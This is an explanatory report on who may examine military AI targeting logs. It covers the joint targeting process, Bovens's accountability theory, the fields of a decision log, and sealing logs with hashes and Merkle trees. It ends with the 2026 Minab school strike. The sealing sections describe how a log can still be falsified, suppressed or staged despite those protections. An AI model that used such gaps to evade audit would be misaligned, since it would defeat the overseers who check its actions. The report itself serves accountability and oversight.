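# Access to military AI decision logs: which inspectors, legislatures and courts should be able to examine how a strike was decided

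## What a combat decision log is, and why keeping one is not yet accountability

A combat decision log is the time-stamped record, made by machines and people, of the steps that lead to a military strike. It might show when an analyst proposed a building as a target, how many civilian casualties a planner expected, and which officer approved the attack. Armed forces kept such records long before they used artificial intelligence, but AI changes what the records contain. Software now searches intelligence data for possible targets, ranks them and suggests weapons, so part of the reasoning behind a strike happens inside a program and can't be reconstructed later unless somebody saves the program's output. Reports of such software in the Gaza war, and the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, raise the question of who outside the armed forces may read these records.

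### One strike, from nomination to damage assessment

Suppose an armed force suspects that a warehouse at the edge of a town holds rockets. The steps in this example follow two published doctrine manuals on joint targeting, NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2021) and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018). Both divide the work into six phases, from the commander's objectives to the assessment of results. The warehouse strike would be deliberate targeting, in which planners prepare an attack on a target they already know about.

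The process begins when an analyst or a program nominates the warehouse. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe reported systems that flag a person whose daily pattern of behaviour resembles that of people already under suspicion. For a warehouse, the resemblance might be in its lorry traffic. American staff then open an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages under a unique code, where they collect intelligence, planning and legal information about the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction *CJCSI 3370.01* sets the structure and content of these folders. If software made the match, a useful first log entry would name the program and its version, the data it used and the score it gave.

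The entry would also record the purpose for which the force had approved the program. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) note in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that Project Maven, an American system, started as a tool for analysing video and operators later used it for targeting. A legal review of the video tool would not have covered the later use, and an entry that gave only the name "Maven" would not show the change.

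The next step is verification, a check on the accuracy of the intelligence. Under NATO doctrine, intelligence staff at least one level of command above the joint force coordinate it. An American commander may also ask the intelligence agencies to vet a target that looks easy to misidentify, or that may serve civilians as well as soldiers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff keep this vetting optional because the agencies could not do it for every target, and the commander keeps the authority to strike even if their reply is doubtful. That reply is among the most valuable papers in the folder for later readers, because it shows which doubts the agencies put in writing before the attack. AI adds the danger of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement. A log can help expose this bias if it shows what else the analyst consulted, and for how long.

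The warehouse then goes before a validation board of operations, intelligence and legal staff. In NATO operations the joint force commander chairs this board or delegates the chair. Its members ask whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and be lawful. The law of war permits attacks only on military objectives and forbids an attack if the expected civilian losses would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If there is doubt, a building that civilians normally use is presumed not to be contributing to military action. Legal advisers may ask for further intelligence before they give an opinion. The board can place the warehouse on the list of valid targets or on a list of targets with restrictions, and protected places go on a no-strike list. In the manual's words, it is "imperative that formal records are kept" of decisions and the advice behind them, above all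 at this stage and when the commander gives approval.

Before approval, planners choose a weapon and a certified analyst estimates the harm to people and buildings nearby. Software may also recommend a munition or map critical infrastructure around the target. If the estimated harm exceeds what the commander has authority to accept, the decision goes to a higher level, which in the American system can be the Secretary of Defense or the President. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, no casualty figure by itself determines the decision. The commander approves, changes or rejects the draft list of priority targets, and in NATO's system the approved list is itself an order to attack. The records from this stage are the weapon calculations, the damage estimate, the target list and the name of the person who approved it.

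Tasking orders carry the decision to an aircrew, who should break off the attack if they find that the target is not military or that civilian losses would be excessive. AI can help track a target during this phase. Blanchard and Bruun cite reports of an Israeli system called "Where's Daddy?", which uses mobile phone location data to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. The records of the attack include orders, mission reports and usually video. Afterwards, analysts estimate the damage, possibly with software that compares images, and recommend whether to strike again. They also document the actual harm to civilians, which a later reader can compare with the harm the planners predicted.

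Many strikes get less preparation than this. In dynamic targeting, where a target appears or moves during an operation, the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know less about the target before they attack. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion forum, describes a hypothetical case in which an ally's AI system sends an Australian commander a strike recommendation with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The article proposes that the operator read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and the origin of its data, and that the commander acknowledge each one aloud before deciding. This would create a usable record of even a very fast decision, though the record could not show whether the commander had time to think.

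### The log and its neighbours

In the warehouse case, the log might contain the line "legal adviser consulted, no objection", with a time. The legal opinion is in the legal office's files, the intelligence is in an agency's database, and the video is on another server. The log and this linked material together make up the decision trail. A reader who has only the log learns that a lawyer gave advice, but not what the lawyer knew.

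An investigation report differs from the trail because somebody writes it after the event, choosing what to include and drawing conclusions. A reader who cannot see the trail has to trust those choices. A public summary is even further from the evidence, because the armed force or its ministry has edited it for release. Outsiders will often have only that summary, since NATO limits target material to people with the right clearance and a need to know. Technical measures such as hashes and sealed records can show whether anyone has altered a log, but they do not give anyone access to it.

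The software in the warehouse example was an AI decision-support system, which finds, ranks or describes possible targets for a person who decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun consider the path from error to harm an important difference between the two. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake in a decision-support system hurts nobody until a person accepts it and acts.

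A log has to record different things for decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. With decision support, the important entries show what the person saw and how they responded. With an autonomous weapon, the last human choices come earlier, when somebody sets the types of target, the area and the duration, and the rest of the record has to come from the weapon's own sensors and software. Some equipment can work either way. The operator of an American Patriot air-defence missile decides on each engagement in manual mode, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages a target independently. Without the mode, a log of a Patriot launch would not show whether a person decided to fire.

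### Who could ask the questions

People often use "accountability" as praise for an official or organisation. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010) distinguishes this sense, accountability as a virtue, from accountability as a mechanism by which one party can call another to account. A force that keeps careful logs may well have the virtue even if no one can call it to account.

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and that judgement can have consequences for the actor. The obligation matters because an actor free to give whatever account it likes is only informing people. The possibility of consequences matters too, though they need not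 be formal penalties. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still obtain redress, and bad publicity can end a career.

A forum in this sense can be a person or an institution. For military strikes, the forums of interest are overseers, which are bodies that have the authority to question a decision and are outside the chain of command that made it. There are four main kinds of overseer.

- **Military inspectors**, such as an inspector-general, belong to the defence establishment but not to the command they examine. They are likely to have the clearances and the technical knowledge. Inspectorates in general have few powers to enforce their findings, as Bovens notes, and draw much of their influence from the minister or parliament to which they report.
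- **Parliamentary bodies**, such as defence committees and commissions of inquiry, question the ministers who answer for the armed forces. The consequences they can impose are political, up to a call for a minister's resignation.
- **Courts** measure a strike against detailed legal standards. They become involved when somebody prosecutes or sues, or, in some countries, when a coroner holds an inquest into a death.
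- **International missions** are teams that the United Nations or another international body sends to establish facts about a conflict. They often depend on the consent of the state concerned to enter its territory or see its files.

### Why a log that outsiders cannot open is internal memory

Under Bovens's definition, accountability requires a forum that can question the actor about its conduct. A forum can question a decision usefully only as far as it can find out how the actor reached it. If only the force that carried out the strike can open the log, an outside forum learns only what that force chooses to tell it. The log may still help officers to remember, to learn and to defend themselves, but it gives outsiders nothing to examine.

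Without the log, outsiders still have other evidence. They can interview survivors, collect weapon fragments, buy satellite images and summon a minister. Such evidence can show what a bomb hit and sometimes what stood there before, but it seldom shows what the approving officer had on the screen or whether a lawyer objected. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people handle a decision that outsiders can hardly tell who contributed what. AI adds more people. An article in Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, points out that with pre-programmed weapons, the people who shape a decision to use force can include programmers and engineers, who may have done so long before the attack. An outside forum without the log can therefore ask questions but lacks a means of checking the answers.

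A dispute over the Gaza war illustrates the difficulty. The Cove recounts that in 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military relied extensively on target lists from a system called Lavender. Personnel reportedly approved its recommendations after about twenty seconds. The military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and that the magazine's figures were baseless. Time stamps, if the system kept them, could settle much of the dispute, but as long as only the Israeli military can read them, nobody else can use them to check either account.

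Making a log public would not be enough either, because a ministry could do so without having to answer to anyone about the entries. Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability, since published information need not reach a forum that will scrutinise it.

The most serious objection is that the chain of command is already a forum. Bovens includes a superior among his examples of a forum, and he describes internal accountability as running down the ranks, with each middle manager answering to those above and questioning those below. Armies fit this description better than most organisations. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 2019 American advisory document according to which the military reports alleged violations of the law of war through the chain of command, and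 commanders can act on them under military law. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, support this arrangement by making commanders responsible for preventing and repressing violations by those under them. A colonel who can read the log, question a captain and start disciplinary proceedings meets every part of the definition.

The objection is right that a log that never leaves the force can support real accountability of subordinates to superiors. The problem is holding senior commanders to account. In the warehouse case, the joint force commander issued the targeting guidance, chaired the board that validated the target and approved the list. If an inquiry reports to that commander, the commander has to judge a decision that was partly their own. A more senior officer can take over the inquiry, but that officer may have set the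 permitted level of civilian harm, and the person at the top of the hierarchy has no superior. As Bovens describes parliamentary government, the chain of accountability continues beyond this point, because the minister answers to parliament and parliament to the voters. Without an outside forum that can check the minister's account, the chain stops at the people with the most authority over the strike.

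AI makes this gap matter more. According to Just Security, harm involving AI is perhaps more likely to result from collective failures, such as poor training, insufficient testing or overreliance on certain data, than from one person's misconduct. Discipline applies to individuals, but senior officers and officials decide to buy a system, shorten its tests or set a pace that leaves ninety seconds for approval, and a captain's disciplinary hearing is a poor place to examine those decisions. According to the same article, critics have often accused states of classing harmful incidents as accidents too readily, when the cause may have been systemic.

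Another defence of the closed log is that officers will take more care if they know somebody may one day read it, even if it stays shut for thirty years. Bovens gives this some support when he observes that many actors foresee a forum's criticism and adjust their policies in advance. But he does not test how strong the effect is, and he complains in his 2010 article that few scholars study accountability rigorously, apart from a narrow line of work in social psychology. Anticipation could also make the record worse, if officers learned to write entries for a future reader or to settle doubtful points by telephone. An officer who is confident that no inspector or judge will ever obtain the file has little reason to fear either, whereas a known power to open it could influence conduct even if rarely used. Because anticipation depends on the chance of disclosure, it supports giving outsiders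 access and is a weak substitute for it.

The law of war does not fill the gap either. It obliges states to repress grave breaches, the most serious violations of the Geneva Conventions, and to suppress all others, and Just Security derives from this a duty to investigate harmful incidents. The law does not specify how a state should investigate or which evidence it must collect. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommends that states "use all feasible means" to gather and preserve evidence, which would naturally include operational logs. But the state carries out the investigation itself. It can send its own military police, reach a finding and keep the file secret, because the duty to investigate does not require it to show the file to outsiders. An overseer who wants the log needs a right of access, meaning a legal power to obtain a record without the consent of the unit under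 examination. That right has to come from a national statute, the procedure of a court, or the terms on which a state admits an international mission.

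## How a strike decision could be recorded and sealed for later inspection

An overseer who opens a decision log may find very little in it, or may be unable to tell whether somebody rewrote it after the strike. To prevent both problems, an armed force must decide before anyone requests the log which facts its software and staff will save at each step, and store them in a form that outsiders can later check for changes. Cryptography helps a good deal with that check, but it can't recover facts that nobody saved.

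### The fields of a useful log

The table lists the main fields and the question each one answers. The entries on the right are invented and continue the example of the warehouse that may hold rockets.

| Field | Question it answers | Invented entry for the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources and their dates | What data did the recommendation rest on, and how old were they? | Satellite image, 11 days old; lorry counts, past 3 weeks |
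| Model version and settings | Which program ran, with what settings, and for what approved use? | Ranking program 4.2; alert threshold 0.80; approved for nominating buildings |
| Prompt and retrieved material | What did the user ask a language model, and which documents did the software fetch? | None: the ranking program takes no prompts |
| Output and confidence | What did the program recommend, with what score, and what did it rank lower? | "Rocket store", 0.87; "grain depot", 0.09 |
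| Warnings shown | Which doubts appeared, on whose screen, and did that person open them? | "Image older than 7 days"; analyst's screen; not opened |
| Operator's activity | What did the operator open, and for how long? | Image, 40 seconds; lorry counts, not opened |
| Changes made | What did people alter, and why? | Aim point moved 15 metres, away from a house |
| Legal advice | Who advised, on which version of the target folder, and with what conclusion? | Legal adviser; folder version 6; no objection to a strike at night |
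| Approver's identity and authority | Who approved the strike, and what power did that person hold at that moment? | Colonel, code 7731; authority for strikes with low expected civilian harm |

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) offers a template for recording automated civilian decisions such as fraud checks. It records the version of every input, the date of the model's last calibration, known faults in the data, and the time between the software's output and a person's response. If a person overrides the software, the entry must keep both the original output and the replacement. Facts that arrive later, which for a strike would include the damage assessment, go into a new linked entry, so nobody has to edit the old one. The template also has a lightweight setting with only ten compulsory fields, which don't include the inputs or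 the model's confidence. A strike log kept on this setting could be mostly empty. Solozobov intends the full version for high-stakes decisions.

Some evidence of how a strike was decided disappears unless the system saves it at once. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence from an AI system by how fast it decays. The full prompt and the documents that the software fetched for it usually vanish when the request ends unless someone logs them. A document store lasts longer but changes as staff add and remove files, so the same search a month after the strike may return different reports. The model is fairly stable, but its developer often holds it and may update it before an inspector arrives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact model version that produced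 it.

The log should have separate entries for the software issuing a warning, the warning reaching a screen, and a person opening it. This distinction matters for the unseen warning at Minab. Even then, a record that an image was open for forty seconds does not prove that the analyst looked at it.

Language-model agents, which plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, need a longer log. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how an agent on the battlefield could direct another sensor at an object, choose between two conflicting reports, and draw on its memory of earlier steps. By the time an officer sees a recommended target, the software may have made many choices about what evidence to gather and discard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers of agents to log the inputs, the tools used,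 the plans rejected and the influence of retrieved information on the agent's decisions. Davidovic doubts that people can exercise real judgement over these stages. A fuller log would not answer that objection, but an overseer could use it to see how much the software had decided before anyone reviewed its output.

A strike log should tie each approval to one set of coordinates, one weapon, one estimate of civilian harm and one version of the target folder. If the entry says only "approved, 14:03", the force could later attach the approval to a different attack. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a similar problem in an invented case, where a firm states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, the agent's own log shows that an employee clicked a confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for that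 recipient and that attachment, so the email contradicts the firm's statement.

The log must also show that the approver had the legal authority to approve the strike. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols for AI agents can confirm a technical permission without establishing the legal authority behind it. Similarly, a colonel's login proves that the system would accept the order, but the log still needs the document that delegated the decision to the colonel.

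### Why a list of actions is not enough

Suppose the warehouse log had only four lines: recommendation at 14:02:10, approval at 14:03:05, weapon release at 14:03:40, and impact at 14:05:10. A bus stopped outside the building at 14:04, and an inspector wants to know whether anyone could still have called off the attack. Perhaps the operator had authority to divert the weapon and could have done so until 14:04:50. Or perhaps diverting it required the consent of a superior who was not on the line. The log would be the same in both cases, so the inspector could not tell from it which one happened.

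Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, generalises this into a criterion of evidentiary adequacy for yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether a person was able to intervene. To support such a finding, a record must classify events in the terms of the legal question, so that a reader can tell an approval from an acknowledgement of receipt. It must also contain the relation between events on which the answer depends. For the bus, that means the authority the operator held at 14:04 and the time left to use it. In Janssen's account, a record without these can raise a suspicion but can't establish the finding, however well it is protected against tampering.

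The logic is hard to fault, but its practical importance is less certain. A military inspector can also read the weapon's manual or interview the operator, and the wider decision trail may supply what the log lacks. Janssen has planned an experiment to test the criterion. One panel of experts will receive bare action logs, another logs with the links between events, and a third records with both links and legal categories. If the panel with bare logs does as well as the panel with full records, the criterion is false or trivial for that setting. The July 2026 report gives no results yet.

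*Brain API* (2026) presents a control system for software agents and compares its full decision record with the ordinary log of a program that admits or rejects requests. All six of the paper's audit questions could be answered from the full record, but only two from the ordinary log. Two of the questions the ordinary log left unanswered concerned alternatives. The developers were testing their own design, so the score deserves little weight, but a targeting log with one proposal and one approval has the same gap, because it can't show whether the officer also saw the possibility that the target was a grain depot.

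A log can also contain every required field without explaining the decision. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, made 164 defective versions of three artificial decision records and ran an automatic format check on them. The check caught every version that lacked a compulsory field and missed all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the limits were blank. Brandes then examined 25 real notices in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts, and in 18 of them no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. Targeting staff with ninety seconds to spare could easily do something similar and paste "valid military objective" into every entry. A program can require every field to be filled in, but a person has to read the entries to judge whether they explain the decision.

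### What re-running the model can show

If the force has kept the model, its settings and its inputs, an inspector can ask the force to run the program again. This may be straightforward for a simple scoring program. It is harder with language models because repeated calls may give different results even with settings meant to prevent variation, as *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) notes. *LLM-42* (2026) traces the problem to computer arithmetic. Computers round numbers during a calculation, so adding the same figures in a different order can change the last digits, and that tiny difference can change which word the model produces.

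Two papers offer partial remedies. *LLM-42* lets a model generate text at full speed, checks the result and goes back when it finds a mismatch. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model replays exactly when it handles one request at a time and its random numbers are fixed in advance. That result is more encouraging for armed forces that run models on their own machines than for those that rent a model on a supplier's shared servers.

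Other methods allow small differences and test whether the output could plausibly have come from the stated model. *DiFR* (2025) repeats the computation with the same random numbers and can detect subtle errors in a provider's configuration. Its experiments cover only text from a single model and leave out some common techniques for speeding up the model. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model in advance, and an auditor later checks that the output stays within a numerical tolerance. Both methods could expose a force that had used one model and archived another.

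An inspector could also use replay to change one thing and see what follows. For example, they could remove the eleven-day-old image from the warehouse inputs and run the program again, many times if its output varies. If the score regularly falls below the alert threshold, the old image probably mattered. *Causal Agent Replay* applies the same idea to agents by altering a single step. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) instead describes software that rebuilds a past run from saved responses without calling the model. This reliably reconstructs the sequence of events, but it can't test whether the model gave those responses, since it takes them from the log.

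No kind of replay can show whether the warehouse held rockets or how far the colonel relied on the score. If the lorry counts were wrong on the day, an accurate rerun will produce the same score from the same wrong counts. Because a model's output can vary between runs, a mismatch on its own is weak evidence of tampering.

### The glass box proposal

The usual tool for detecting tampering is a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Anyone who runs the same program on the same file gets the same code, and in practice any alteration produces a different one. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. If an outside body holds the hash while the armed force keeps the file, the file becomes a sealed record. The force can still alter or destroy the file, but the outside body will notice when it asks to see the record.

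Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, designed such a seal for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but permit remotely controlled ones. New software could convert the same armed drone from one to the other, but states would regard an inspection of that software as far too intrusive. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed a six-step scheme to check after an attack whether a person had ordered it.

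1. The control station records the video and data in front of the operator, a camera view of the operator's hands and console, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. Those codes might sit in physical keys without which the weapon will not work.
2. The stretch of recording just before and during the order to attack becomes the main record, and the state keeps it.
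3. A "glass box" at the control station stores the hash of that record with the time of the order. The name contrasts with a black box, because the design of its hardware and software is open to everyone.
4. The station sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon. This box also notes when the weapon fires and stores a hash of the weapon's own data. If the weapon fired before the order, the order can't have caused it.
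5. An international treaty body regularly collects the hashes during inspections and checks that the boxes work.
6. When a doubt arises about an attack, the body asks the state for the record and compares it with the hash.

Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist, restated the plan eleven years later in *Verification Is Possible* (2024). He suggests a delay of some months, probably not much more than a year, so that the data no longer help an enemy. The treaty body could pick attacks at random or in response to suspicion, for example if a reaction was too fast for a human or a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could control. States could also send the hashes over a secure link between inspections. Altmann thinks the idea could be useful even without a treaty, if states trusted an intermediary to hold the hashes.

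For AI decision support, the recording starts too late. It would show the colonel at the controls but not the old image, the unopened warning or the score that put the warehouse on the target list. A force would have to seal entries throughout the process, from target nomination to damage assessment. It should seal each entry as staff make it, because a hash exposes only changes made after someone outside the unit has received it.

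The proposal also seems to underrate what a stolen database would reveal. Gubrud and Altmann expect a thief to find only "strings of gibberish", but each unreadable hash has a time beside it, so the list would show how many attacks the force made and when. Delivering the hashes later would reduce this risk but would give a dishonest unit longer to prepare a false record.

### Showing one field and hiding seven

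Under the 2013 paper's proposal, a state could reveal selected details of an attack. If the state sealed the record with a single hash, an inspector would need the whole record to check it. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets the inspector check selected details without seeing the rest. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) uses one to let the United States and Russia check single facts about each other's warheads, and the same method would work for a strike record.

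The warehouse record has eight fields, because the ranking program took no prompt. The fourth field in the table holds the warnings. The force first adds a salt, a long random number that it keeps secret, to each field. Without salts, an outsider could guess the contents of short fields. For example, if only 200 officers could have approved the strike, the outsider could hash all 200 names and look for a match.

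The force then hashes each salted field, which gives eight codes, *h1* to *h8*. It joins neighbouring codes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four codes. Repeating this step leaves two codes, then one, called the root. On the day of the strike, the overseer receives only the root.

Months later an inspector asks which warnings appeared. The force hands over the fourth field, its salt and three neighbouring hashes: *h3*, *h12* (which covers fields 1 and 2) and *h5678* (which covers fields 5 to 8). With *H* for the hash program and a plus sign for joining two pieces of text, the inspector computes:

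- *h4* = *H*(salt 4 + field 4)
- *h34* = *H*(*h3* + *h4*)
- *h1234* = *H*(*h12* + *h34*)
- root = *H*(*h1234* + *h5678*)

If the result matches the root that the overseer already holds, the warning field has not changed since the day of the strike. The other seven fields stay secret, including the intelligence sources and the colonel's name. Even in a record with 1,024 fields, checking one field would require only ten neighbouring hashes.

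The hashed text of each field must include the field's label, or the force could present a harmless entry as the warning field. Opening one field can also reveal what is in others. Perry shows how an inspector who learns that a warhead did not travel during an operation can infer where it was beforehand. In the warehouse record, opening the legal advice would reveal that the lawyer had considered a night strike. Somebody has to work out such inferences before choosing which fields to open.

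### Drawing records at random

No inspectorate could read every record of a long air campaign, but it can learn a lot from a random sample. Suppose a force has sealed several thousand strike records, and 5 per cent of them have a defect that an inspector would recognise, such as a missing estimate of civilian harm or an approval timestamped after the weapon's release. If the inspector draws 60 records at random, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.95^60, or about 0.046, so the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one defective record.

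In *Part III* of a report series on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) apply the same formula to factory checks on AI chips. Inspectors who test one chip in every thousand have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised chips.

The result depends heavily on how common the defects are. If only 1 per cent of the records are defective, an inspector who draws 60 has about a 45 per cent chance of finding one, and would need to draw 299 to get back to 95 per cent. The result also depends on whether inspectors recognise the defects. If they notice only half of the defective records they read, the chance in the original example falls from 95 to about 78 per cent. Random sampling works well for discovering careless habits but is unlikely to find a particular crime, since one unlawful strike among 1,000 has a 6 per cent chance of being in a sample of 60. To find one, an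 overseer needs the power to name the strike it wants to see.

The overseer must itself choose which records to inspect, and it must hold all the hashes before it announces its choice. If the force says it has lost a chosen record, the inspector should count that record as defective, since otherwise losing files would be the easiest way to pass.

### What a seal cannot prove

If the analyst typed "no civilians observed" into the warehouse record without looking, the hash will still match for as long as anyone keeps the file. Brandes writes that a false record passes every check. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners on record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who noticed a change in their organisations thought it was positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing and content of records or falsified them.

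In Perry's scheme, states have their own reasons to keep the underlying data accurate, because an inaccurate warhead database could lead to a lost weapon and foreign satellites might expose a fake database. This protection extends only partly to strike logs, because a wrong map reference causes the force trouble at once, but a made-up consultation with a lawyer may cause none.

A unit could also stage the whole record. An officer can move the controls in front of the camera after software has in effect chosen the target, and Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a command was the act of a particular person. Prompt sealing still makes lying harder, because a unit has to prepare a false record before it knows how the strike will turn out. It can't wait until it learns that children were killed and then add a false entry saying that a lawyer was consulted.

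Comparing hashes can't reveal a strike that nobody logged, because a missing record has no hash. Zhao distinguishes integrity, meaning that no one has changed the entries, from completeness, meaning that none is missing, and argues that completeness requires a second record that the party under examination does not write. For air strikes, the obvious candidate is the list of munitions spent. If the depot issued 412 bombs, 10 came back and the logs account for 395, the overseer should ask about the other seven. The overseer should also check that every logged strike matches a bomb on the list, because one that doesn't may have been made up. The storekeepers serve in the same armed force, so their list is only partly independent. It also doesn't show which targets the software nominated and people rejected, which an overseer would need to know to judge how often staff disagreed with the software.

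Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, identifies further weak points in a working prototype of a sealed log. The prototype numbers its records in sequence, so deleting one later leaves a visible gap. But whoever controls the signing key can suppress records before sealing them, or show different versions of the log to different readers, unless an outside witness compares the copies. The prototype also accepts whatever model name and time stamp another program supplies. A sealed entry could therefore read "ranking program 4.2, 14:02:10" without any check that version 4.2 ran or that the clock was right.

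An attack drone that explodes on its target also destroys the second glass box, the one on board. Altmann proposes that before the attack, the weapon send its data to the control station, where a computer would store and hash them. This loses much of the value of a separate record, because both halves of the evidence end up in the same place. Jamming could also cut the link in the last seconds before impact.

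A seal can't restore a record that the force has erased. The overseer would know that a record existed, and when, but not what was in it.

### What engineers have built by late 2026

The cryptography works and is fast enough. Beshane's prototype sealed 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor. The typical time to confirm a record rose from 0.14 milliseconds to 16 when the prototype had to wait for the record to reach permanent storage first. A high-volume website might find that too slow and prefer to confirm first and save later, at the risk of losing records in a crash. A targeting cell has no such reason to take that risk, since even a ninety-second approval leaves ample time for a 16-millisecond delay.

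Perry's system comes closest to the military use. It took 157 milliseconds on average to seal an entry and 77 to check an opened field. Each entry passes through both an American and a Russian hash program, so neither country has to trust the other's. The system can also prove that a hidden entry obeys the treaty's rules, although each proof took about 33 minutes to produce. The US State Department was shown a prototype in 2023. The tests used invented warhead data. A warhead moves through a known list of sites and operations, so its history is far easier to record in fixed fields than a disputed judgement about a building.

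Parts of such a recording system already exist. Altmann observes that armed forces routinely record their remotely controlled attacks. Solozobov describes a published format for battle-management software that links each output to the data and algorithms behind it, so an operator can trace a bad recommendation to its source. The format works only if every program involved sends its messages through one shared system.

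The glass boxes exist only as a proposal. In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann called their plan "initial thinking", and in 2024 Altmann still listed development, simulation and hardware tests as future work, along with a systematic study of cheating. The treaty body that would collect the hashes, perhaps modelled on chemical weapons inspections, does not exist either. Aarne and Petrie have considered security chips that could prove whether a drone's software requires a human decision, but call the idea "quite speculative". They do not know how to stop a state from replacing such a chip when war begins, or how to let foreigners check its installation without showing them the rest of the drone.

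Altmann regards political will as the main obstacle, but a national log needs no treaty, and the gap here is in purchasing procedure. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) follows an imaginary targeting program through the Pentagon's procedure for buying software. Other Pentagon documents set expectations for accountability and human control, but the procedure requires no dedicated document on human oversight of AI. A buyer could therefore complete the procedure without specifying that the software must save the warnings it displays or the time an operator spends on them. If the software didn't save that information, no inspector could recover it after a strike.

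## The Minab school strike, 2026: Congress and the Pentagon's own investigators

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab during classes. The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader, and US forces were attacking the area. Within two weeks reporters had outlined the cause, mostly from unnamed officials. Members of Congress spent months asking the Pentagon for its findings and the evidence behind them.

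Even the number of missiles is uncertain. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports two Tomahawk cruise missiles, while an Associated Press reconstruction published in The Philadelphia Inquirer in July (2026) reports only "at least one". President Trump's account has also changed. He first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks, and then told reporters in March that he would accept whatever the military investigation found (Al-Monitor, 2026). On 24 June he said "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

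Counts of the dead differ too. The Minab prosecutor's final figure is 156, which Crust News breaks down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars (2026), a British group that documents civilian harm, counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Egypt Independent, and Stewart and Ali cite Iranian officials as saying that more than 175 children and teachers died. US senators wrote that at least 168 people died, while House members put the number at 175 or more. Both groups described the school as a girls' school, although 73 of the 120 pupils in the prosecutor's count were boys.

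### How a school stayed on the target list

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly aimed at coordinates from a database of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. According to Crust News's summary of the preliminary findings, that database still listed the school as part of the Guard compound. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer in March, dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, about ten years before the war, and an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. In March, investigators did not yet fully understand how the old data had reached CENTCOM, according to the New York Times report in The Nightly's *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*.

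At least one analyst seems to have identified the building as a school in a 2019 note, according to The Decoder's summary of several press investigations. The analyst wrote the note in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database. The agency oversees both that database and its intended replacement, and the switch is behind schedule. When Bloomberg asked about these faults, a spokesperson did not address them directly and pointed to the thorough work of the agency's analysts.

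Other reports describe a failure much closer to the attack. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff had ignored them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays their view that this contributed directly to the strike. People should also have made a final check. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), reviewers usually look over each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything that seems odd to image-analysis software that compares satellite pictures for changes. It is unclear whether anyone requested that comparison for Minab.

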